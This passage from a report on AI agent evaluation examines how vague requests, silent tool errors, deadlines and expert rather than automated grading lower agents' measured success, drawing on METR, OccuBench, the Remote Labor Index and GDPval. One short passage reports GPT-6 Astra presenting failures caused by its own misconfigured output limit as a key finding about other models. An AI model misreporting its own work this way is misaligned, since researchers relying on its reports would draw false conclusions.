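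Models differed in how often they asked the user questions. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and its success rate on the vague variants rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs, and its success rate stayed at 79%. Instructions can change how often a model asks. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described the user as sitting beside it, and 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. Its performance still improved about two-thirds as much with the busy-executive instructions.

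Vague wording can do more harm than an obvious gap. Pu and colleagues observed that agents often made a confident wrong guess when a request mentioned "the file" without identifying it, but were more likely to notice that something was missing when the request left out the file altogether. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results with earlier models, which were poor at telling vague requests from complete ones. Talking to the user, however, improved their performance on vague requests by up to 74%.

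### Faulty tools

*OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added faults to 382 tasks from occupations such as emergency triage and customs processing. A language model simulated the software that a person in the job would use. Some faults were visible errors, such as a timeout, and others were silent, such as a list missing most of its entries or an out-of-date value. Each run contained two faults, each affecting two consecutive tool calls. An agent could get the correct data by trying again.

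Nine leading models completed 67.5% of the tasks when there were no faults, 62.6% when errors were visible and 53.4% when errors were silent. Silent errors lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 79.6% to 70.4% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 71.5% to 53.9%. When Hu and colleagues mixed visible and silent errors and raised the number of errors from one to four, Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 71.5% to 60.2%.

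The main difficulty is noticing a silent error. In the supplier import, this could be a misread date that still looks like a date, whereas a missing file would be a visible failure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents treated a faulty result as a problem. They did so in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where nothing was wrong, so some of the detections were probably false alarms. Adding an instruction to check each result didn't help.

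Tool failures lower the scores of large models too. *Bench2Robust* (2026) reports results for seven models on ten sets of tasks with tool failures. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points, although some of the smaller drops could be noise. Larger models sometimes lost fewer points, but two models that solved about 90% of a set of telecom tasks under clean conditions still lost about 20 points. Neither this comparison nor the one by Hu and colleagues tested successive releases of one model under the same faults.

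### Deadlines, changing conditions and costly mistakes

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a simulated smartphone on which messages arrive and events happen while the agent works. In one task, the agent has to ask colleagues who is ordering a cab and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The researchers ran such tasks both with the simulated clock running and with it stopped while the model was thinking.

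Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded on 26.7% of the tasks when the clock stopped and 8.1% when it kept running. GPT-5, set to reason at length, fell from 34.4% to zero. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 succeeded on 5.2% with the clock running, but it did much worse on most other kinds of task than it did with long reasoning. Longer reasoning can therefore widen this gap while improving an agent's performance on other tasks. The models date from 2025, and faster computers could reduce the problem without making models more capable.

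Evidence about changing conditions is weaker. Froger and colleagues also wrote tasks in which plans change partway through, for example because a friend proposes another time for a meeting. GPT-5 with long reasoning solved 40% of these, compared with 69% of tasks that mostly required carrying out a series of steps. But the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways, so something other than the change of plan could explain the gap.

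Limited resources and irreversible mistakes are also hard to isolate. They are common in simulated businesses such as *Vending-Bench* (2025), where an agent runs a vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed its orders had arrived when they hadn't. It failed to restock the machine, tried to close the business and then sent emails protesting the continuing fees. The run shows that one wrong belief can lead to a series of errors, but there was no matching version in which the mistake was easy to undo. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the sequel to the vending-machine test runs for a simulated year and adds suppliers who act against the agent. Because the sequel makes both changes at once, comparing the two tests wouldn't separate their effects.

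### From a drop in success to a delay

Percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks with different starting scores. METR's curve offers a common scale, because it also gives the increase in task length that would cause the same drop:

doublings of task length = (ln(odds in the clean version) − ln(odds in the messy version)) / β

The table uses β = 0.6, METR's typical value. The deadline figures are for Claude 4 Sonnet only, and the others are averages across models.

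| Messy feature | Clean version | Messy version | Same effect as making the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message after failed requests | 59% | 51% | 1.5 times as long |
| All of an employee's files instead of about nine | 76.7% | 68.0% | 1.7 times as long |
| Short request without details | 46.8% | 40.4% | 1.4 times as long |
| Visible tool errors | 67.5% | 62.6% | 1.3 times as long |
| Silent tool errors | 67.5% | 53.4% | 2 times as long |
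| A clock that runs while the model thinks | 26.7% | 8.1% | 5 times as long |

In METR's regression, one messiness factor had about the same effect as making a task 1.5 times as long. Except for deadlines, the experiments found effects of similar size, which makes it more plausible that messiness causes much of the drop METR observed. The conversion is rough, though, because β comes from METR's tasks and the benchmarks measure success differently. One scores whole chains of requests, and another scores separate criteria.

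Another approach is to ask how many model releases it takes to make up for a drop. Without faults, Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 completed 61.3%, 65.2% and 71.5% of the occupational tasks, a gain of 10.2 points over two releases, or 5.1 points per release. Silent errors cost Opus 4.6 17.6 points, so

lag = 17.6 / 5.1 ≈ 3.5 releases

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a little over four months per release, so the lag is about 15 months. Even without this extrapolation, Opus 4.6 did worse with silent errors than Opus 4 did without them.

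The delay is much shorter on METR's scale. The drop for Opus 4.6 corresponds to about 1.3 doublings of task length, or less than five months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. The estimates differ because the Opus models improved slowly on the occupational tasks. They improved much faster on the chains of coding requests, where completion without feedback rose from 39.2% for Opus 4.8 in May 2026 to 66.7% for Opus 5.5 in September. At that pace, the average 8-point drop from missing feedback equals about five weeks of progress.

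A given drop in success therefore doesn't always correspond to the same amount of time. These calculations also assume that models improve equally fast with and without the messy feature. The comparison of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra supports this assumption for missing feedback, but it covers only two models.

### Combined, natural and ungraded mess

Most of these experiments change one feature at a time, but the supplier import has eight of METR's messiness factors. If each factor independently had the same effect as making a task 1.5 times as long, all eight together would have the same effect as making it about 26 times as long. But features can also worsen each other's effects. For example, a silent tool error does more damage if nobody checks the result, and missing feedback does more damage in a long project. Cuadron and Gupta found that the odds of failure roughly doubled with each additional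 unnoticed mistake in the earlier work.

One remedy, such as letting the agent ask questions, can also solve several problems at once. When Pu and colleagues removed one detail from a request, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 61% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 74% when it could. When they removed two, it solved 39% when it couldn't ask and 81% when it could. The second missing detail seems to have hurt only when the agent couldn't ask, although the two groups contained different tasks. Adding up the effects measured in separate experiments therefore won't reliably predict performance on a real job.

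The mess in these experiments is also artificial. The simulated user has the original request and answers immediately, while a real colleague may be away, may misremember, or may never have decided on the right answer. In these experiments, an agent can recover a deleted detail by asking, but nobody at the company has decided which of the two contradictory examples is correct.

Results from simulated workplaces can also depend on which model simulates the occupational software. When Hu and colleagues switched that model to GPT-5.2, the average success rate of eight agents fell from 67.9% to 29.3%, even without deliberate faults. In one case, GPT-5.2 invented two empty hospital rooms. The agent sensibly put a patient in one of them and failed because the scoring rules required a different room.

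Automatic grading can exaggerate the harm from vague requests. The hidden tests still require details that the shortened request omits, so an agent may make a reasonable choice and fail. A real user might have accepted the result or corrected it with one sentence.

Automatic grading also limits which kinds of mess researchers can study. A program can check whether an agent recovered a missing detail or met a deadline, but not whether a colleague would use the result. Hua and Lian used a language model to grade most of the criteria in the pharmaceutical company, and it agreed with experts on about 94% of a sample. But they had first written down what a good result had to contain, and experts had reviewed each criterion. To study work that people can judge only once they see it, researchers have to change the grader instead of the task.

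## Work graded by experts instead of automatic tests

METR has twice kept the task the same and changed the grader, asking people whether they would accept code that agents had written. A typical coding benchmark counts a task as solved if the code passes every test. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and comes with documentation. Requests rarely state these criteria, so a change to a real project usually has at least two of METR's messiness factors: human scoring and unstated scoring rules.

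### Passing the tests and being ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 tasks from two open-source projects, a library with 8 million lines of code and a testing tool with 100,000. Maintainers had already completed every task, in 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for their own versions. METR gave the tasks to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without showing it the tests.

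The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. METR's staff then picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand. They found none that a maintainer could merge into the project without further work.

| Defect | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
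| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these defects. Apart from errors in the core function, they were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed.

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The request was clear, and the maintainer had written 26 tests. The maintainer's function calls an existing function to count the characters, while the agent wrote new code to do this. Both versions pass the tests as long as they return the right text, but accepting the agent's version would leave the project with more code to maintain.

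Four passing submissions is a small sample. Even if half of all such submissions were ready to merge, METR would have found none among four about one time in 16. The result is good evidence that submissions that pass the tests are often not ready to merge, but not good evidence that they almost never are.

Some of the work judged "not ready to merge" was mostly finished. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole task. The average for all 15 submissions was 42 minutes. METR's staff made these estimates by comparing the agent's code with the maintainer's, and describe them as very rough. If they are about right, a maintainer who started from code that passed the tests would save up to 50 minutes, minus the time needed to read and understand that code.

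The tasks came from a trial in which METR had found, to its surprise, that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so it should have been able to do many of the developers' tasks. METR suggests that the extra repairs explain part of the discrepancy. The agent passed the tests about as often as METR's benchmark would predict for tasks of this length, so the tasks were not unusually hard to program, and the difficulty lay in meeting the maintainers' other expectations.

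Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so they need much more documentation than a script that one person will use for a week. METR also used a simple scaffold and spent only a few hours refining its instructions, so a company that told its agent about the project's conventions would probably get better results.

### Maintainers as graders

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study with actual maintainers as reviewers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest judged patches (proposed code changes) for 95 tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, released between June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). For each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it or request changes. The main analysis covers 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's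 tests, and METR counted patches that had failed the tests as rejected.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers, without knowing which patches were whose. The projects had merged all 47 years earlier, yet the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a score of 100% means doing as well as the human patches:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of patches accepted / 0.68

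The agents' adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below their test score. METR's figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

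The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. By a rough calculation, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is well above zero throughout the range.

About half of the passing patches were good enough here, compared with none in the 2025 study. The tasks were much smaller, which probably explains a lot of the difference. The human versions changed about 17 lines of code on average, versus more than 500 in the earlier study. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because it hadn't told the agents to write any. In the earlier study, 14 of the 15 submissions lacked adequate tests.

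Some of the rejections were about style, such as code that was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. In others, the maintainers found that a patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, although it had passed every test. Besides judging style, expert graders can therefore catch functional errors that tests miss. In the supplier import, the equivalent would be a script that runs without errors but books some orders twice.

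Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI warns that the tests attached to open-source changes can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution, so an agent that solves the problem differently may fail. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch on only one task. At that rate, correcting the error would raise the agents' average acceptance rate by less than two points. However, the 31 patches weren't a random sample, and SWE-bench Verified had already been screened to remove tasks with unfair tests. On benchmarks without such screening, strict tests could offset more of the gap.

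### Whether acceptance rose more slowly than test scores

The 24-point gap in 2024 and 2025 is little help in predicting how agents will perform on messy work in 2027 without knowing how the gap was changing. METR estimates that the agents' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores. The published figures imply that the acceptance rate rose about 18 points a year and test scores about 28.

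This is the most direct evidence so far that the trends differ, but it is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from acceptance rising about 1 point a year faster to rising about 20 points a year more slowly. METR calls the result suggestive.

The result also depends heavily on GPT-5, the only model in the study that didn't come from Anthropic. GPT-5 passed almost as many tests as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but wrote code of substantially lower quality. When METR kept only the models that were the best on the benchmark when they were released, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. The slower trend could therefore reflect one company's priorities in 2025 rather than a general difficulty with work that people judge.

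The results also differ across the three projects. Acceptance rose more slowly than test scores for Sphinx (by 21 points a year) and pytest (by 24 points a year). For scikit-learn, acceptance rose 12 points a year faster than test scores, but that difference could be due to chance.

Percentages can create a false gap between trends, as the earlier examples with METR's curve showed, so the odds of success are worth checking too. Around the averages in this study, the odds of passing the tests roughly tripled each year, while the adjusted odds of acceptance multiplied by about 2.3. Acceptance still rose more slowly on this scale, so the use of percentages doesn't fully explain the gap, though the uncertainty is just as large.

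The reasons for rejection changed from model to model in a way that suggests code quality improves later than the ability to pass tests. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality. A study that ended with Opus 4 would have found a widening gap between test results and maintainers' decisions. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but METR had noticed something compatible with it in 2025. Its reviewers saw the agent make decent, if incomplete, progress on documentation and tests, which could mean that these skills improve at a similar pace but lag behind.

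METR also converted the results into time horizons, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each task takes a person.

| Model | Released | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by the maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | about 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | about 9 |
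| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | about 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | about 7 |

The gap appears to have more than tripled in 15 months, but more than half of the increase came between the two oldest models, and the ratio then moved up and down. SWE-bench Verified gives task lengths only in broad ranges and has few very short or very long tasks, so most of the maintainers' horizons are guesses about tasks shorter than almost any in the benchmark. METR's 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months shorter for the tests to 2 months longer, a range METR considers too wide to take seriously.

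The ratios may also be too high. The maintainers rejected some good human patches, and METR doesn't mention correcting these horizons for that. Without a correction, an agent that always matched the human programmers would succeed only 68% of the time. If METR made no correction and its typical β of 0.6 applies here, the horizons based on maintainers' decisions would be about three times too short, and the sevenfold ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be closer to twofold.

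### Contractors, maintainers and whose time counts

A horizon also depends on whose working time defines the length of a task. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on fixes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make these fixes, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times.

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that Kwa and colleagues should have drawn a harsher conclusion from this. Most software development depends on knowledge of the project and happens in much messier conditions than a benchmark, so on this view a scale based on how long newcomers take measures the wrong thing.

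The criticism is fair if someone reads a four-hour horizon as four hours of an experienced employee's work. It applies less to forecasts, because a constant factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which would take 8 to 15 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. The factor would matter more if it grew with task length, but in METR's small samples it was smaller on longer tasks.

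The measured gap between graders also depends on whose working time defines task length. SWE-bench's task lengths are estimates of how long engineers who know the code would take. Kwa and colleagues gave six SWE-bench tasks to contractors, who took far longer than the estimates on the short tasks but hardly any longer on the long ones. Using these results to convert to contractor time changes Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 50 minutes to roughly 92 under automatic tests, and from 8 minutes to roughly 44 under maintainer review. The gap shrinks from sevenfold to about twofold, although the agent's work and the maintainers' verdicts are unchanged.

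Six tasks are too few for a precise conversion, but the example is still a reason not to multiply the corrections. Dividing METR's main horizon by 7 because maintainers are stricter than tests, and again by 10 because maintainers are faster than contractors, may count much of the same difficulty twice. The drop in the acceptance rate is the safer number to use because it doesn't depend on anyone's working time.

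### Objections to the experts' grades

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so their decisions are clearly inconsistent. But most of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches. METR also asked the maintainers to rate how close each patch was to being ready to merge. The human patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%. When METR counted every patch that passed the tests and scored above 80% as a success, the agents' scores were still about half their test scores and rose about 10 points a year more slowly. Disagreement about finishing touches therefore can't explain the gap.

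Maintainers who scored changes to METR's own code agreed much more closely than contractors did, which suggests that expert grading works better when the experts know the project and not just the field.

Maintainers might also judge AI patches more strictly than human ones. METR hid the origin of the patches, but an experienced reviewer can sometimes guess it from the style. The human patches were already part of the projects, so a maintainer might have recognised some of them. Either would make the gap look larger than it is. Other parts of the design favoured the agents, since the maintainers ignored missing tests and knew the patches had passed automatic tests. Reviewing the same issue several times didn't make the maintainers noticeably harsher or more lenient.

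More seriously, the agents had only one attempt. A human programmer usually submits a draft, reads the maintainer's comments and revises it, sometimes several times. The 47 human patches were final versions, so the study compares agents' first drafts with people's finished work. METR doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. Some of these problems might need only a comment such as "you forgot the documentation".

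How much a round of comments would help is unknown. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a bare failure message raised completion by 8 points. A maintainer's comments contain far more information, so the improvement could be larger. First drafts still matter, because if a maintainer has to read every draft closely and explain what is wrong with it, the agent saves less time than its final success rate implies.

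Another AI model could do some of this reviewing. METR considers this important for the future because companies could also use the reviewer's grades, if they were good, to train models on work that no program can score. The evidence that models can grade well is mixed. The models that judged finished code for Cuadron and Gupta were right only about half the time. The model that graded work in the simulated pharmaceutical company usually agreed with experts, but it had a detailed list of requirements. A model reviewer may therefore do well once experts have written down what they want, but messy work often lacks such a list.

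The maintainers' standards could change. People need readable code and documentation partly because they forget things and read slowly, so agents that maintain a project by themselves might need less of both. METR thinks this is somewhat unlikely, since documentation and good structure become more useful as a project grows, whether people or agents work on it. But open-source projects may well adjust their rules as agents write and review more of the code.

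Both studies are also old for this field. Their newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released fourteen months ago. If the horizon by the maintainers' standard was 8 minutes then, it would now be about two hours if it had doubled every 3.6 months, or about half an hour if it had doubled every seven. Repeating the study with current models would show which rate is closer much better than further analysis of the old data, but it would need longer tasks because current agents would solve too many of the 17-line fixes.

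The finding that still holds despite these objections is that agents score lower under human review than on automatic tests. METR now cites this drop as one reason why even an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs.

### Judgment in AI research

A maintainer at least has a settled idea of what good code looks like, but researchers may disagree about what counts as a good result, and they may wait months to find out whether an idea was right. METR has started to test AI agents on research because their ability to do it affects whether AI could speed up AI development.

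In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues say model capabilities are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". The update covers the longer tasks used to estimate the new horizon of about a work week, as well as open-ended tasks that test whether a model can judge quality when no program can check the answer.

Designing AI evaluations is close to METR's daily work, so the METR researchers who grade the designs know what they need and would use a good one themselves.

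Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work that requires judgment, but Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes METR as rating the newest models "borderline above the bar". METR's quoted wording is better evidence than Faisal's paraphrase, so the newest models have probably reached the bar or come close. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, which is consistent with this if the bar is a minimum standard of competence, since a job applicant's proposal can be good enough for an interview without being good enough to carry out.

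The absence of useful designs is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. The news accounts mention a human comparison for another of the judgment tasks but not for this one. If METR's staff found only one in ten of their colleagues' proposals useful, a model that was equally good would produce no useful designs in a set of ten about a third of the time. In the maintainer study, comparing agents' patches with human ones reduced the gap from 35 points to 24. A similar comparison here could show that the models are closer to people than this result suggests, or that experienced researchers nearly always do better.

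The comparison with people comes from the task of scoring philosophical arguments, on which models did worse. This task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test listed in METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) that uses a dataset of arguments that already have ratings. The test involves human judgment but is easy to grade, since a program can compare a model's scores with the existing ratings. People don't agree perfectly about philosophy, so human performance is a more sensible target than a perfect match with the ratings.

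A test of this kind has the same weakness as METR's other tasks. Once a dataset of ratings exists, AI companies can train models on similar data, and models could learn to predict what raters like without getting better at judging new ideas. Higher scores would then be weaker evidence about models' research ability than their current shortfall is.

In a pre-release evaluation in June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's previous evaluations, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

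The contrast is useful because both results come from one model, and a weak model would have failed at the software too. Clean tasks also don't test the choice of what to measure, because the task's author has already made it. But this was a single research task, and METR's summary doesn't compare the model's choices with those of human researchers. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

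In the autumn, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on another such task, Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. The strongest conclusions still come from work that a program can score. METR (2026) describes the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". The main evidence was a version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

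METR limits its claim of progress to verifiable tasks, so the evaluation doesn't show whether judgment improved as much, though the grades for evaluation design did rise over the past year. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on them, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

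Slow feedback is the hardest part of this work to test, and expert grading captures little of it. Maintainers judge a patch when they read it, before anyone has spent a year building on it. METR's researchers can score the design of an evaluation without building it, but a design that looks good may be easy for models to cheat on. To test whether an agent can choose a good research direction, someone would have to follow several of its choices for months and compare the results with those of directions that people chose. At the current pace, the agent would be two or three doublings out of date by the time the results came in.

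## Paid professional projects as a test

Researchers can test an agent by giving it a job that a client has already paid for and asking whether a client would accept the agent's version. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 240 projects, most of them from freelancers. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, according to the score table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

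### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the index together. They hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work at an average of $41 per project. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the freelancer's finished work.

The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633, and the longest took 450 hours. Common kinds of work include video, computer-aided design, graphic design, games, audio and architecture. One project was a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voice recording.

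Three judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's version is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but an agent's work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design.

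The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every success, and two of them re-judged 50 random cases without finding any work that the judges had wrongly rejected. However, a sample of 50 is still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score.

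### What went wrong in 2025

The best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, and GPT-5 completed four. Many failures had little to do with subtle professional standards. Across roughly 400 evaluations, judges found these problems, sometimes several in the same piece of work:

| Problem | Share of agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
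| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Files inconsistent with each other | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one. In architectural projects, a house could look different in each picture. Agents often couldn't check such work because doing so meant watching a video, rotating a 3D model or playing a game. They did better when the result was mostly text, code, sound or a single image, as with a logo or an interactive chart.

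The failures had become less obvious by mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows a ring by Claude Fable 5 that looks much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone are crude on close inspection. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge had to open the 3D model to discover this.

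### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard rose slowly at first, then rapidly. The later scores in this table come from Anthropic.

| Agent | Score published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | first half of 2026 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
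| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Better models don't account for all of this, because the agents also got far more help. In 2025, an agent spent an average of $2.34 per project, and some agents had a default limit of one hour. In the mid-2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and more than 30 professional programs. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also acted as a demanding client, inspecting each draft and sending it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improved results, but not by how much.

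Anthropic's table doesn't identify the judges of the 41.3% score. The time limit for judges also matters more than it used to. In 2025 they had up to 20 minutes per project and needed 11 on average, because most flaws were obvious. A judge with 20 minutes could easily miss a fault in Fable 5.2's work that a client would find after a week of using it. Epoch AI, which reviews other groups' benchmarks, has not reached a verdict on the *Remote Labor Index* and labels its page "Not enough info".

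Human judges are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match the human pass rate on four older agents, about 3%. This judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.3% and 8.3%. Success since the older agents had risen about sixfold by the automated judge's grades but had only roughly doubled by the human judges'. Both graded the same work, so the choice of grader alone can create a large difference in the measured trend. METR's study of code maintainers similarly found that test scores rose faster than acceptance.

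### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office jobs instead of freelance projects. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own past work. The tasks come from 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average. An agent receives a request, often with reference files, and has to produce something like a spreadsheet, slide deck or report.

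For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the agent's work with a professional's, spending more than an hour on each comparison. They weren't told which was which, but some of the agents' work contained clues to its source. OpenAI's models used many dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

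Most models lost mainly because they didn't fully follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, which disappeared when the researchers told it to look at its files before submitting them. That instruction, together with some changes to the scaffold, raised its score by about five percentage points.

Scores on GDPval rose quickly. Towards AI's *TAI #183* gives 12.4% for GPT-4o, 38.8% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI released in December 2025, four months after GPT-5. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed four projects and GPT-5.2 completed six. With so few successes, chance could hide a real improvement as large as the one on GDPval.

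GPT-5 did at least as well as a professional on 38.8% of GDPval's tasks but only 1.7% of the index's projects, although both benchmarks use real work and human judges. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, and the kind of work probably explains most of it. GDPval leans towards research and writing, while the index consists largely of visual and audio work. The index also excludes content writing because AI could already do many such projects. Two equally realistic benchmarks can therefore give very different impressions of what agents can do.

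### Tasks from Epoch AI's own staff

Epoch AI has tested agents on work its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. These tasks are closer to an ordinary job than those in either of the larger benchmarks, because agents have to gather the context themselves. In the first full test, in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

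The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. However, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The agents did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while the staff designer's was clean and simple.

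GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment that required it to test other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first.

In November, Hong tested the two models that lead Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores. Neither they nor the four other models in the test met the standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

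This seems hard to reconcile with 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, but the October results show that a small test provides only weak evidence. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on the index, and an agent with that chance of success on each of 11 unrelated tasks would fail all of them about one time in nine. Epoch AI had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that agents have mastered keeps a test useful for finding weaknesses, but it also keeps the score low while agents take over more of the work.

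### How messy the projects are

Paid work isn't necessarily messy by the time it reaches a benchmark. Scale AI chose freelance projects because they are self-contained and have a clear brief, a price and a defined result. The index excludes work that requires talking to the client, working in a team, using the client's live systems or waiting to see whether the result succeeds. If a brief or a file was incomplete, its makers asked the freelancer for the missing material. They also told agents not to ask questions.

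The supplier import would have failed this selection, because the programmer needs a colleague's help and can't tell until the end of the month whether the script is right. By contrast, the brief for the bathroom redesign explains the notation on the floor plan and mentions a door between the living room and the veranda. On a messier job, a designer might learn about the door only by visiting or asking.

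The table below shows informal ratings of typical tasks on METR's messiness factors. It leaves out ten factors, including a changing environment and irreversible mistakes, which would be absent from most tasks in all three sets.

| Factor | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | Epoch AI's staff tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-explicit scoring description | Yes: the client's standards go beyond the brief | Yes: experts also judge style and layout | Yes: agents must infer the house style |
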